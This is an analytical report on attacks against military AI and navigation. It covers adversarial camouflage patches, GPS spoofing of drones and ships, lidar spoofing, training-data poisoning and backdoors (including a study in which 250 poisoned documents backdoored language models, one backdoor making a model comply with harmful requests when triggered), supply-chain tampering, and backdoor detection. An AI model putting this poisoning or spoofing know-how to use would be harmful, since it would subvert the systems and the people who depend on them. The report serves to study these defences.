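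The US Army Research Laboratory funded *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes software that restyles a vehicle to match its surroundings, or something common in the scene such as grass, while lowering the detector's confidence. To test it physically, Fang and colleagues photographed 3D-printed models, calculated a camouflaged version of each photograph, projected it back onto the model and photographed the model again. Detection confidence clearly dropped. But in this procedure the attacker knows in advance what the camera will see, as with Shrestha and colleagues' 24 separate patterns. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model changes of viewpoint.

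Full-size tests are rarer. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports tests of printed patches on three real cars, seen from about 40 and 60 metres up, both above the height at which RAND's patches stopped working. Roof patches cut the detector's average confidence to between 20 and 34 percent of normal in a street, and to between 21 and 75 percent in a car park. At 34 percent of normal, a car that usually scored 0.9 would score about 0.31, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it, but one with a threshold of 0.3 would still detect it. By the same measure, strips laid around the car worked best in digital tests but did worse than roof patches in the street.

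These results need some caution because the attack was white-box and was tested on a single older detector. The paper's table of physical results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may come from that earlier work. The paper also doesn't include a physical comparison with an ordinary patch of the same size. In Woo and Lee's digital test, a random roof patch reduced the detector's mean average precision from 56 to 20 and a calculated one reduced it to 6, so most of the drop came from covering the roof with something.

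Shrestha and colleagues made that comparison for all their simulated results. Between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success against four detectors came from having any object of that size on the vehicle. They also photographed two die-cast model vehicles with and without a printed decal. The decal never worked in the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated range of heights.

Twenty-one failures don't prove that the true success rate is zero. If it were 13.3 percent, there would be a 5 percent chance of 21 failures in a row, because 0.867 to the 21st power is about 0.05. That makes 13.3 percent the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. The simulation had predicted 12.1 percent, which is below that limit, so the test was too small to show whether the decal did worse in reality. The researchers add that the limit applies only to their models, not to full-size vehicles outdoors.

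In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested camouflage for people by printing a calculated pattern on a long-sleeved shirt and trousers and filming one wearer outdoors from a drone. They report that the clothes remained effective against five detectors as the wearer's pose and distance changed, but don't state the distances.

None of these trials took place in combat. The striped Russian trucks are the closest battlefield parallel, but accounts of them include no evidence that anyone calculated the stripes to fool a detector.

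### One frame in a hundred

Yan and colleagues measure success as the share of video frames in which the detector misses the person. Zhang and colleagues argued that even an excellent score would not hide a moving vehicle. At 30 frames a second, a patch that fools the detector in 99 percent of frames would still let it detect the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. They considered this enough for clever software to track the vehicle.

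According to a note in the study, this figure assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. In practice, frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical, so a patch that works in one will usually work in the next. The table keeps the 99 percent success rate and changes only how long each result lasts.

| How long each result lasts | Average time between exposures | Chance of staying unseen for 10 seconds |
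|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 3.3 seconds | 5% |
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 90% |
| 10 seconds | About 17 minutes | 99% |

The physical tests suggest that an attack's success or failure lasts from frame to frame. RAND's patches worked or failed depending on the drone's height, which changes slowly. Shrestha and colleagues' 21 pairs of photographs covered seven poses. The decal barely changed the detector's confidence in six poses and lowered it by an average of 0.15 in the seventh. This persistence also works against the attacker, because a drone that reaches a height or angle at which the pattern fails will detect the vehicle in frame after frame.

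A tracker that requires three detections in five frames filters out isolated exposures. If errors are independent from frame to frame and the chance of detection is 1 percent per frame, three detections would fall that close together only about once every hour and a half. RAND's "clever" software would have to act on single detections, and would then have to deal with every false alarm. It could separate real detections from false ones if the real ones lined up along a road at a plausible speed. Longer exposures would meet the ordinary tracker's threshold, so they endanger the vehicle more even though they are rarer.

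### Delay, decoys and strike drones

Even a pattern that eventually fails may be useful, because a vehicle often needs to stay hidden only until it reaches cover. If each detection result holds for a second, a vehicle with the same patch, which works 99 percent of the time, has a 55 percent chance of crossing open ground for a minute without being detected. If the result for each frame were independent, the vehicle would have almost no chance.

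Zhang and colleagues expected defenders to retrain a model quickly after discovering an attack. They estimated that installing a software update takes hours but developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks. How long defenders take to notice the attack depends on luck and on how often they check the system, since an attack that hides something is designed to leave no sign. By the time they notice, a vehicle hidden this way may have completed its mission.

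The study also covered only hiding, and left decoys to later work because of limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference. Under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation, an attacker who wanted false alarms could cause one every 3.3 seconds with a pattern that looked like a tank in only 1 percent of frames. Software that treated every detection as a possible vehicle would have to follow up each one.

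RAND's scenario of long-distance surveillance also differs from much of the war in Ukraine, where small drones attack from close by. At short range a camera can see a small pattern clearly, which helps the side trying to fool it. But CSIS found that Ukrainian drones recognised targets at an average distance of about 1 km, and a drone flying at 100 km/h crosses the last 100 feet in about a second. A patch that worked only within those last 100 feet would have to break an existing lock to protect the vehicle, which neither RAND nor the later trials tested.

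## False satellite navigation signals and other sensor spoofing

Most long-range drones rely on global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS and the European Galileo, to reach the right area, and a strike drone's camera is no use until the drone gets there. These systems work without machine learning, but an autonomous vehicle acts on the position they give it, so an enemy who can falsify that position can defeat the vehicle without knowing anything about its AI.

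### How a receiver calculates its position

Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get the distance. Its cheap clock is always slightly wrong, so it has to solve for the clock error as well:

measured distance = |*p* − *s*| + *c* × *b*

Here *p* is the receiver's position, *s* the satellite's position, *c* the speed of light and *b* the clock error. The three coordinates of *p* and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. Light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so tiny changes in timing matter. If an attacker delayed every signal equally, the receiver would calculate a different clock error but the same position. To change the position, the attacker has to delay each signal by a different amount, so that the signals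 are all consistent with one false position.

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, and their signals reach the ground weaker than the receiver's own electronic noise. A jammer 20 km away is a thousand times closer. Because signal strength falls with the square of the distance, each watt the jammer transmits arrives about a million times stronger than a watt from a satellite, if nothing blocks the path.

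Imitating satellite navigation signals takes more skill than jamming them. But civil signals have published specifications and no encryption or authentication, as Bhatti and Humphreys point out in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*. Military GPS signals are unpredictable by design, which makes them much harder to forge.

A careful spoofer first sends false signals that match the real ones at the target's antenna but are slightly stronger, so the receiver switches to them without any apparent change. The spoofer then gradually shifts their timing, which moves the calculated position away from the true one. A crude spoofer overpowers the real signals without matching them first, which makes the calculated position jump.

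### Why spoofing can be worse than jamming

A drone's autopilot can respond to jamming by hovering, turning back or switching to other sensors. Spoofing gives the autopilot no reason to do any of these, so it keeps navigating and corrects errors that don't exist. If the receiver falsely places the drone 50 metres east of its route, the autopilot flies it 50 metres west.

Navigation software usually combines GNSS with motion sensors and uses GNSS to estimate the sensors' errors, so false signals can also corrupt this backup. A spare GNSS receiver doesn't help, because it picks up the same false signals. Bhatti and Humphreys argue that designers built such backups to handle faults, not deliberate attacks.

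Crews can fail to notice even a lost GPS signal. In 1995 the antenna cable of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* came loose, and its GPS unit switched to estimating the position from compass and speed. The crew didn't notice, and the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 31 km off its track. Manufacturers then made signal loss more obvious on the bridge, but this doesn't protect against spoofing, because the signal never disappears.

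### The Texas demonstrations

In June 2012, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys attacked its own drone with false GPS signals at White Sands, New Mexico. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes how the drone hovered 60 feet (18 metres) above the ground, 620 metres from the transmitter, with a safety pilot standing by. The false signals indicated that the drone was rising, so its autopilot flew it downwards. The drone took its height from an altimeter and ignored GPS height, but its software still used the vertical speed from GPS, which was enough to make it descend.

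The team found it easy to make a drone crash but hard to steer it precisely, because the spoofer's operator has to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment and predict how its autopilot will react. An army defending a city can settle for making drones crash.

A year later the team spoofed the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht, off the coast of Italy with the captain's agreement. They made the yacht appear to drift sideways at 0.5 metres per second, as an ocean current might push it. The captain corrected for the false current and steered the yacht off course. At 15 knots, a sideways drift of 0.5 metres per second changes a yacht's course by less than 4 degrees but adds up to 200 metres in under seven minutes. No alarm went off, and Humphreys told UT Austin News, in *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013), that "the chart display and the crew saw only a straight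 line". People on board could feel the yacht turning, but an unmanned vessel would have nobody on board to notice this.

Bhatti and Humphreys later ran the yacht's data through a detector that compared GPS with the compass and the assumed speed. It did not detect the slow drift until the yacht was more than 200 metres off course. When they increased the drift to 2 metres per second, the detector caught it in time in four out of five runs, which differed only in when the checks began. They calculated that the chance of missing the worst kind of slow attack was 90 percent for a ship with 200 metres of room on either side, but close to zero for a ship with 7 km of room.

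The yacht was easier to spoof in one respect, because the spoofer was on board and always had the ship's true position. A distant attacker would have to track the ship to get its position.

### Iran's captured drone

In December 2011, Iran captured a CIA surveillance drone with only slight damage to its underside. An Iranian engineer said in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's control links, which made it fly home on GPS alone, and had then fed it false coordinates so that it landed in Iran.

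Shepard and colleagues called this account "highly questionable", because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. They mention other experts' conjecture that would make it possible, which is that Iran might have jammed the military signals and spoofed the civil ones, if the drone's makers had programmed it to fall back on those. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*, a university account of the Texas test, notes that neither the CIA nor the Pentagon had explained how Iran got the drone intact. The Texas test showed that false civil signals can bring down a drone that relies on them, but it is not evidence that they brought down this one. A rough landing after a malfunction would fit the damage equally well.

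### Drones and missiles over Ukraine

Ukraine uses false signals to send Russian drones off course. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research organisation, notes that spoofing can sometimes steer a weapon away from a populated area without anyone having to shoot it down.

The best published figures give the number of drones that disappeared but not the cause. The Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025) counts 7,974 drones launched between 1 March and 12 May 2025. Ukraine shot down at least 4,188, another 999 hit their targets, and 2,785 (35 percent) were "lost". For a different two-month period, the Institute for the Study of War put the share lost to electronic warfare at 45 percent, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*.

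A drone counted as "lost" may have been spoofed or jammed, broken down, or run out of fuel. The launches also include unarmed decoys, which made up about 40 percent of the total in late 2025. If the share was similar that spring, Russia launched about 3,200 decoys, more than the total number of lost drones. In principle, every lost drone could have been a decoy that ran out of fuel. That is unlikely, but the number of armed drones Ukraine diverted can't be determined from these figures.

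Russia's response is better evidence that interference was working. Russia replaced the drones' eight-element antennas, which can block signals from chosen directions, with sixteen-element ones. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, reports that the share of drones hitting their targets rose from 2–3 percent at the start of 2025 to 17 percent in December, or 29 percent if only armed drones are counted. In July a member of Night Watch, a Ukrainian electronic warfare team, told the newsletter Trench Art (2025) that Ukraine was losing the war on the Shaheds.

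The antennas may explain only a small part of that rise. Anokhin also credits targets closer to the front, video links that let operators steer the drones, and above all the number of drones. CSIS's *The New Salvo War* attributes a similar rise to drones flying higher and better-timed attacks. Nobody has published a comparison of drones with old and new antennas on the same routes. The 2025 hit rates are also out of date. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is now losing 95% of its Shaheds to Ukrainian interception* describes a sharp fall in the drones' effectiveness since then.

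The data on missiles are even more limited. The Snake Island Institute reports that Ukraine intercepted 36 percent of missiles in January 2025 and 64 percent in December, but it does not separate out any that electronic warfare diverted.

### The Baltic and the Middle East

Ships broadcast their GPS positions to avoid collisions, so researchers can look for spoofing in their tracks. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025 for impossible movement, such as speeds above 60 knots or positions on land. Because a captain can also falsify a ship's own broadcasts, the study kept only anomalies that many ships shared.

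They found 31 zones, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. In 14 zones ships seemed to jump onto straight lines, and in 11 they seemed to sail in circles. Several ships off Israel appeared at the same moment to be near an airport in Jordan, possibly as a side effect of spoofing aimed at drones. An alert crew would notice such crude effects. The method ignored deviations of less than 5 km, so it would have missed an attack like the one on the yacht.

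Crude spoofing can still do serious harm. In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea after a spoofing incident and was stuck for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues found the same false straight lines at that spot in January. They also found sustained spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the 2026 war with Iran.

Interference near Hormuz now affects up to 1,000 ships a day, and shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional navigation (Harding, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, 2026). Most of those ships were probably waiting or sailing elsewhere in the region, since the British maritime security office UKMTO counted only 39 full transits of the strait in the first week of August, about 4 percent of normal traffic (*Voluntary Reporting Area Overview*, 2026).

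*SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) records frequent signs of spoofing in the Baltic between December 2025 and February 2026, mainly around Kaliningrad and St Petersburg. It also suggests that an attacker might choose spoofing for a large area because jamming the same area would take far more power.

Airliners over Stockholm reported strong interference on 21 and 22 November 2026. The Swedish Transport Agency saw no sign of a natural cause but declined to blame any state without evidence, according to InternetUA's *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (2026). *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) reports that a Danish naval officer pointed mainly to Russia, while an analyst suspected a ship that had switched off its tracker. Both suspicions could be correct. *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026), from RNTF, a group that campaigns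 for backups to GPS, similarly links a ship to the interference with Dutch aviation on 9 November. The effects on aircraft have been modest so far. A Finnair flight broke off its approach to Kuopio, but changed runway and still landed on time.

### Navigating without trusting the signal

Inertial navigation needs no outside signal, so no radio transmitter can jam or spoof it. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, gyroscopes measure turns, and software adds these up from a known starting point, along with any measurement errors. A constant acceleration error *a* puts the position off by ½*at*² after a time *t*. An error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, puts it off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. A tilt of 0.06 degrees that the gyroscopes miss has the same effect, because the software counts a small part of gravity as movement. An accelerometer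 a hundred times more accurate would be only 18 metres off after ten minutes, but it would cost far more, and a cheap drone may fly for hours.

Inertial sensors can expose a sudden false jump in position but are much worse at detecting a slow drift, which looks like their own error. The yacht took 400 seconds to drift 200 metres, and in that time the cheaper accelerometer would have been wrong by 800 metres.

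Directional antennas act earlier, by reducing reception from the direction of the interference. In theory, an antenna with *n* elements can block *n* − 1 directions, so the change from eight to sixteen elements raised the limit from 7 to 15. The defender can respond by using more transmitters and spreading them out. The 2025 survey *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* notes that coordinated spoofers can also defeat receivers that check which direction a signal comes from. Larger antennas also add weight and cost, which matter less on a Shahed than on a small drone.

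Galileo lets receivers authenticate its civil signals cryptographically. The satellite sends a short code calculated from its data with a secret key and releases the key later, so a forger can't calculate a valid code in time. But this proves only that the data came from Galileo, and the receiver calculates its position from the signals' arrival times. An attacker can therefore record genuine signals and retransmit them with a delay to mislead it about its position. Authentication also doesn't stop jamming, and it achieves little if the receiver switches to unprotected signals when the protected ones fail, as the American drone may have done over Iran.

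A drone can also compare its camera's view with a stored map. Each match gives a fresh position and cancels the accumulated inertial error. Matching gets harder the longer the drone goes without a match, because the software has to search a larger area. With the cheaper accelerometer, that area is a circle of about 1,000 square metres after one minute, but after ten minutes it covers 10 square kilometres and may contain several similar crossroads. Snow, cloud, darkness, open water or a bombed-out town can also make the view unlike the map, which is the same distribution shift that degrades target recognition.

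An enemy can create these conditions with smoke or by altering landmarks. The tyres placed on Russian bombers may have been meant to disrupt image matching in missiles in a similar way. A false match would give the drone a wrong position without raising an alarm, as a spoofed signal does. Causing one is probably harder than hiding a single vehicle, because good software compares many features and discards those that disagree. The attacker would have to change a large area along a route that only the other side knows.

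### Lidar, altimeters and optical flow

Drones also use sensors that measure distance and movement directly. Lidar times the reflections of its own laser pulses, and a radar altimeter does the same with radio waves sent to the ground. A false echo that arrives 100 billionths of a second early makes a surface seem 15 metres closer. An attacker has to predict the next pulse to send an early echo, because repeating the last one always produces a late echo. An optical-flow sensor compares successive pictures of the ground to estimate the drone's movement. Light patterns moving across the ground could make a hovering drone drift along with them.

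In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Xiao and colleagues fired laser pulses at a real lidar to see how many false points they could add to its picture. They then added such points to recorded data and ran it through Baidu's self-driving software, whose workings they knew in full. When they calculated where to put the points, the software reported a nonexistent obstacle just ahead about 75 percent of the time. In a simulated drive, the false obstacle made the car brake from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second. They didn't attempt the attack on a moving vehicle, where the laser would have to stay aimed at a small sensor.

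## Poisoned training data and compromised suppliers

An attacker who corrupts the training data for a vehicle's software can work far from the front, months before the vehicle operates, while a spoofer has to reach the vehicle's sensors during operation. The corrupted data also puts the same fault into every vehicle that carries the model.

The crudest data poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy, for example by mislabelling many training images. Developers will probably notice this when they test the model. Targeted poisoning makes a model wrong about one thing, such as a new type of launcher, so only a test that includes the launcher can reveal it. A model with a backdoor recognises the launcher correctly unless a chosen trigger, such as a painted mark, appears in the picture.

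A poisoned model keeps its fault even if everything it receives after training is true. This differs from feeding false reports or images to a finished model, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the errors stop when the false data stop.

### How a model learns a trigger

An attacker could copy some training images of tanks, add a small yellow square to each copy, label the copies "truck" and mix them in with the clean images. The model can then fit both the clean and the altered images only by using the square to decide between "tank" and "truck".

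The arithmetic is simplest in a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs. For each image, training changes a weight in proportion to

(predicted answer − correct answer) × input

One input is 1 if the square is present and 0 if it is absent. On a clean image this input is 0, so the image has no effect on the square's weight. Only the poisoned images change that weight, and they all push it the same way. Suppose an ordinary tank scores 4, which the logistic function converts to 98 percent confidence in "tank". If the poisoned images push the square's weight to −8, a tank without the square still scores 4, but a tank with it scores −4 and the confidence drops to 2 percent.

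An accuracy test on clean images therefore can't reveal the backdoor, however many images it uses. If the developers take their test images from the poisoned collection, the result is even more misleading, because the false labels make the model's mistakes count as correct answers.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced backdoors of this kind in image classifiers. Its first experiments used handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel as the trigger. Across 90 versions of the attack, each making the classifier read one digit as another, the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The trigger failed on at most 0.09 percent of images.

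The researchers then trained a traffic sign detector to read a stop sign with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as a speed limit sign. The detector misread 90 percent of stop signs with the square. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for a detector trained without the backdoor. The researchers also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector reported a speed limit sign with 95 percent confidence, though they tested only one photograph.

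The backdoor partly survived retraining for another task. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on clean images of Swedish signs, it scored 74.9 percent without the square and 61.6 percent with it. Strengthening the backdoor beforehand lowered the score with the square to 45.1 percent, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3 percent. A network with no backdoor scored 72.7 percent on clean signs, so the lower accuracy might have made a careful buyer suspicious.

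A trigger has a practical advantage over an adversarial patch because the attacker can choose its design freely, including a plain shape that a camera picks out easily. But the attacker needs some access to the model's training, and in these experiments had complete control of it.

### The 250-document experiment

Armed forces use large language models, and Probasco and Bresnick mention reports that Iran used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. Large language models learn from more text than anyone can check. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

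Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made up of an ordinary passage, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They counted the backdoor as working if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

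Poisoning the training data with 100 documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. If the attack had required a constant share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents. The simple model above suggests that this is because clean text without the trigger does little to weaken what a language model has learned about it.

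The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model. Souly and colleagues taught two models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, the attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The backdoor in the experiment is still far from a usable weapon. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and teaching a model to misreport one particular brigade might take many more documents. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

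The figure of 250 doesn't apply to a drone's target detector either. The largest model was trained on text equivalent to about 150 million documents the length of the poisoned ones, whereas TNO trained its vehicle detector on 360 photographs, which a person can look through in an afternoon. But developers who start from a downloaded model also inherit whatever its makers trained it on.

### The supply chain of a military model

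Few armed forces build a model entirely by themselves. The table lists the main things they get from others, who could tamper with each, and what access they would need.

| Component | Who could tamper with it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Open pretrained weights | The publisher, or someone posing as the publisher | An account on a model-sharing site |
| Public images and text | Anyone whose material the collection includes | Control of a website or an upload account |
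| Commercial imagery | The vendor's staff, or an intruder | Permission to change files in the vendor's archive |
| Labels | Contracted labellers | A job with the contractor |
| Software libraries | A maintainer or an impostor | The ability to publish a package |
| Chips | The designer, manufacturer or shipper | The design files, factory or shipment |
| Battlefield footage | The enemy in front of the camera | No access to any computer |

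Ukraine trained publicly available models on classified battlefield data, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025). Classification protects the added data but does not remove any tampering already in the original model. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models (Smith and Ingram, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, 2025). They were ordinary malware packaged as models, and they ran hostile code on the computer of anyone who loaded them.

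Public image collections often consist of files on many separate websites. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could buy the expired address of one of these sites and replace its files. Developers who downloaded the collection later would get the attacker's files from a source they already trusted. According to the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), the American armed forces are especially exposed to such tampering because they rely on open, commercial and foreign datasets.

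Labellers can do damage without technical skill, since a deliberately wrong label looks like an honest mistake. Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, which an adversary could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied this route much less than poisoning through the web. Insiders can also interfere with training directly. Reese and colleagues cite news reports that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged the training of a model.

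In late 2022, attackers published a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. A standard installation tool gave priority to the public copy, so it downloaded the attackers' version, which stole user names and private files. Malicious code on a developer's machine could also have altered training files, though this package did not poison any model. AI coding assistants create a newer risk of the same kind. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets or models can make such assistants run malicious code.

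Tampering with chips requires the most access, so it is mostly limited to states and large manufacturers. But attackers have another opening, because developers have to compress a model to run it on the cheap chips in a small drone. Smith and Ingram describe research in which rounding a model's parameters during compression activates a hidden behaviour. The full-size model can then pass every test while the compressed copy on the drone misbehaves.

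### Intrusion and insiders

Smith and Ingram argue that an ordinary cyberattack on an AI system is often more practical than a mathematical one. An intruder who can change the model's files can edit its parameters, slow the system down or flood its users with false alarms, without working out which training examples would produce the desired error. This argument applies only to an intruder who already has access, and getting access is the hard part if the model is on an isolated military network.

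Poisoning still gives an intruder an advantage over direct sabotage. He can corrupt the data once and leave, and the developers then train the backdoor into the model themselves and copy it into their backups. Reinstalling the software from those backups also restores the backdoor.

In the Lieber Institute article, the US Army lawyer Aaron Conti proposes that the United States covertly poison its adversaries' military AI. He considers recruiting an engineer the surest way to do this, but also the hardest and riskiest. He warns that if a poisoned system killed civilians, its owner might blame the United States.

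### The enemy in front of the camera

An enemy can influence what a model learns without an agent or a hacker, because he controls what his own forces look like. Target recognition models need continuous updates with real battlefield data as the enemy changes how he evades them, according to CSIS. In March 2026, Ukraine opened its data to allies who want to train drone software. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) describes constantly updated datasets that include millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights. The same data train the networks that detect targets in Delta, RBC-Ukraine reports.

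Lohn calls one version of this method "creating false precedent." In his example, an attacker first distributes a harmless program that resembles his malware. Antivirus software learns to treat such programs as safe, then lets the malware through. The dummy lorries at El Alamein misled German analysts in much the same way.

The enemy can control what appears in battlefield images but usually can't control how they are labeled. If an analyst correctly labels a striped truck as a truck, the enemy has helped improve the detector. The enemy benefits if the analyst gets the label wrong, or if a correctly labeled image contains a misleading clue. For example, if every launcher in the footage is under the same kind of netting, the next detector may learn to recognize the netting and miss a launcher without it.

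Decoys could add many wrong labels to training data. In the earlier example with 20 launchers and 80 decoys, the software identified 18 launchers and 40 decoys as launchers. If engineers used those 58 detections as new training images of launchers without checking them, 69 percent would show decoys. Suppose the retrained detector mistook 80 percent of decoys for launchers instead of 50 percent. In the next search, it would report 64 decoys alongside the 18 launchers, and the share of correct alarms would fall from 31 to 22 percent.

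This kind of poisoning is hard to aim. The enemy doesn't know which footage the developers will select or when they will retrain, and he can't inspect the resulting model unless he captures a copy. He also has to keep up the false pattern long enough for it to enter the data.

Faster retraining shortens that wait. The US Navy has signed a $99.7 million contract for software that would let its underwater drones learn to recognise new mines in days instead of months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones*. The navy intends to use it in the Strait of Hormuz, where Iran decides which mines the drones encounter. Both misleading examples and corrections could then reach the model within days.

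Sharing training data spreads bad examples along with good ones. If an analyst labels a decoy as a real launcher, several countries' models may learn the same mistake. Ukraine's platform lets partners train models without direct access to its sensitive databases. This protects secrets but probably also makes it harder for partners to check the images themselves.

### Searching for backdoors

The American intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models. This approach suits a buyer who receives a model but never sees its training data. In each round, test teams that included NIST trained clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted programs to tell them apart. Early rounds used image classifiers, and later rounds included language models.

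Weight analysis, one of two methods that emerged for detecting backdoors, looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has similar models for comparison, but a backdoor's traces are hard to find among the parameters of a large one.

Trigger inversion searches for the trigger by calculating, for each label, the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to most inputs. If changing 2 percent of an image makes the model label almost anything a "truck", while every other label requires changing 20 percent, the model probably has a backdoor. This was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially on larger models, but it takes a lot of computing. A full search of a large language model is infeasible because text has too many possible triggers.

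Clean models caused many false alarms. They learn shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans because an attacker can exploit them like planted ones. The networks that identified MSTAR vehicles from the surrounding ground had learned a similar shortcut.

False alarms matter more when real backdoors are rare. Suppose one downloaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 95 percent of backdoored models but flags 5 percent of clean ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag about 50 clean ones and probably the backdoored one, so only about 2 percent of its alarms would be correct.

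Detectors can also miss backdoors that work only some of the time. In one round of tests on language models, the four best detectors perfectly separated the original backdoored models from the clean ones. On a later set of 12 models that included weaker backdoors, the worst of the four did little better than guessing. Detectors for question-answering models lost much less accuracy in a similar test. An unreliable trigger might still be useful to an army that can show it to the enemy's drones many times.

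A backdoor is hard to remove even after it has been found. The TrojAI teams could reduce a backdoor's effect by retraining the model or deleting parts of the network, but they couldn't guarantee that the model was clean, and its normal performance sometimes suffered. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem.

No government has publicly confirmed that anyone has poisoned a military model. When the TrojAI researchers ran their detectors on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attacks, and their final report states that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". That is reasonable evidence against widespread backdoors in public models, though the detectors could have missed some. It is much weaker evidence about classified models, which outsiders can't scan. A backdoor also has no visible effect until someone triggers it, and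 an army that discovered one would have good reason to keep it secret.

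## False data and AI-generated fakes in intelligence

A model with clean training data still gives wrong answers if it reads false reports. Decision-support systems take in much material that their owners neither collect nor control, such as ship positions and social media posts, so an enemy can mislead them without touching the software. Generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, has made false reports much cheaper to create.

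### What a decision-support system reads

The American Maven system searches data from satellites, data brokers, military drones and sensors, and social media for people and objects of interest, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. An intelligence official quoted in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations* said operators now see a picture that updates every 15 minutes and is built from "dozens, if not thousands" of data sources.

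The software turns each item into a record with a time, a place and a description, then links records that seem to concern the same thing. For example, a satellite image might show a long shape at a pier, a radio broadcast might give a tanker's name at that spot, and someone might post a photograph of the harbour. The software can merge the three into one record with more confidence than any of them would justify alone. If the broadcast is false, the merged record attaches the wrong name to a real ship. Analysts also use one source to decide where to point another, so a false broadcast can lead them to aim a satellite at empty sea.

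Some of these sources are much easier to falsify than others. To falsify a satellite image, an enemy has to break into a computer or change something on the ground. Ships and aircraft broadcast their positions in radio messages that carry no proof of who sent them. American Affairs describes how phone apps pass their users' locations to the advertising market, where data brokers buy and resell them. Soldiers can falsify this location data without any technical skill by leaving their phones in barracks, and anyone can write a false public post.

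The problem of false data is older than machine learning. During the Vietnam War, the US Air Force used computers to process data from sensors in the jungles of Laos, hoping to find North Vietnamese supply convoys. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the project mildly successful at best and "easily spoofed by the enemy on the ground".

### False ship positions

Large ships must broadcast their identity, position, course and speed through the automatic identification system (AIS). Shore stations and satellites pick up the broadcasts, and websites combine them into maps of the world's shipping.

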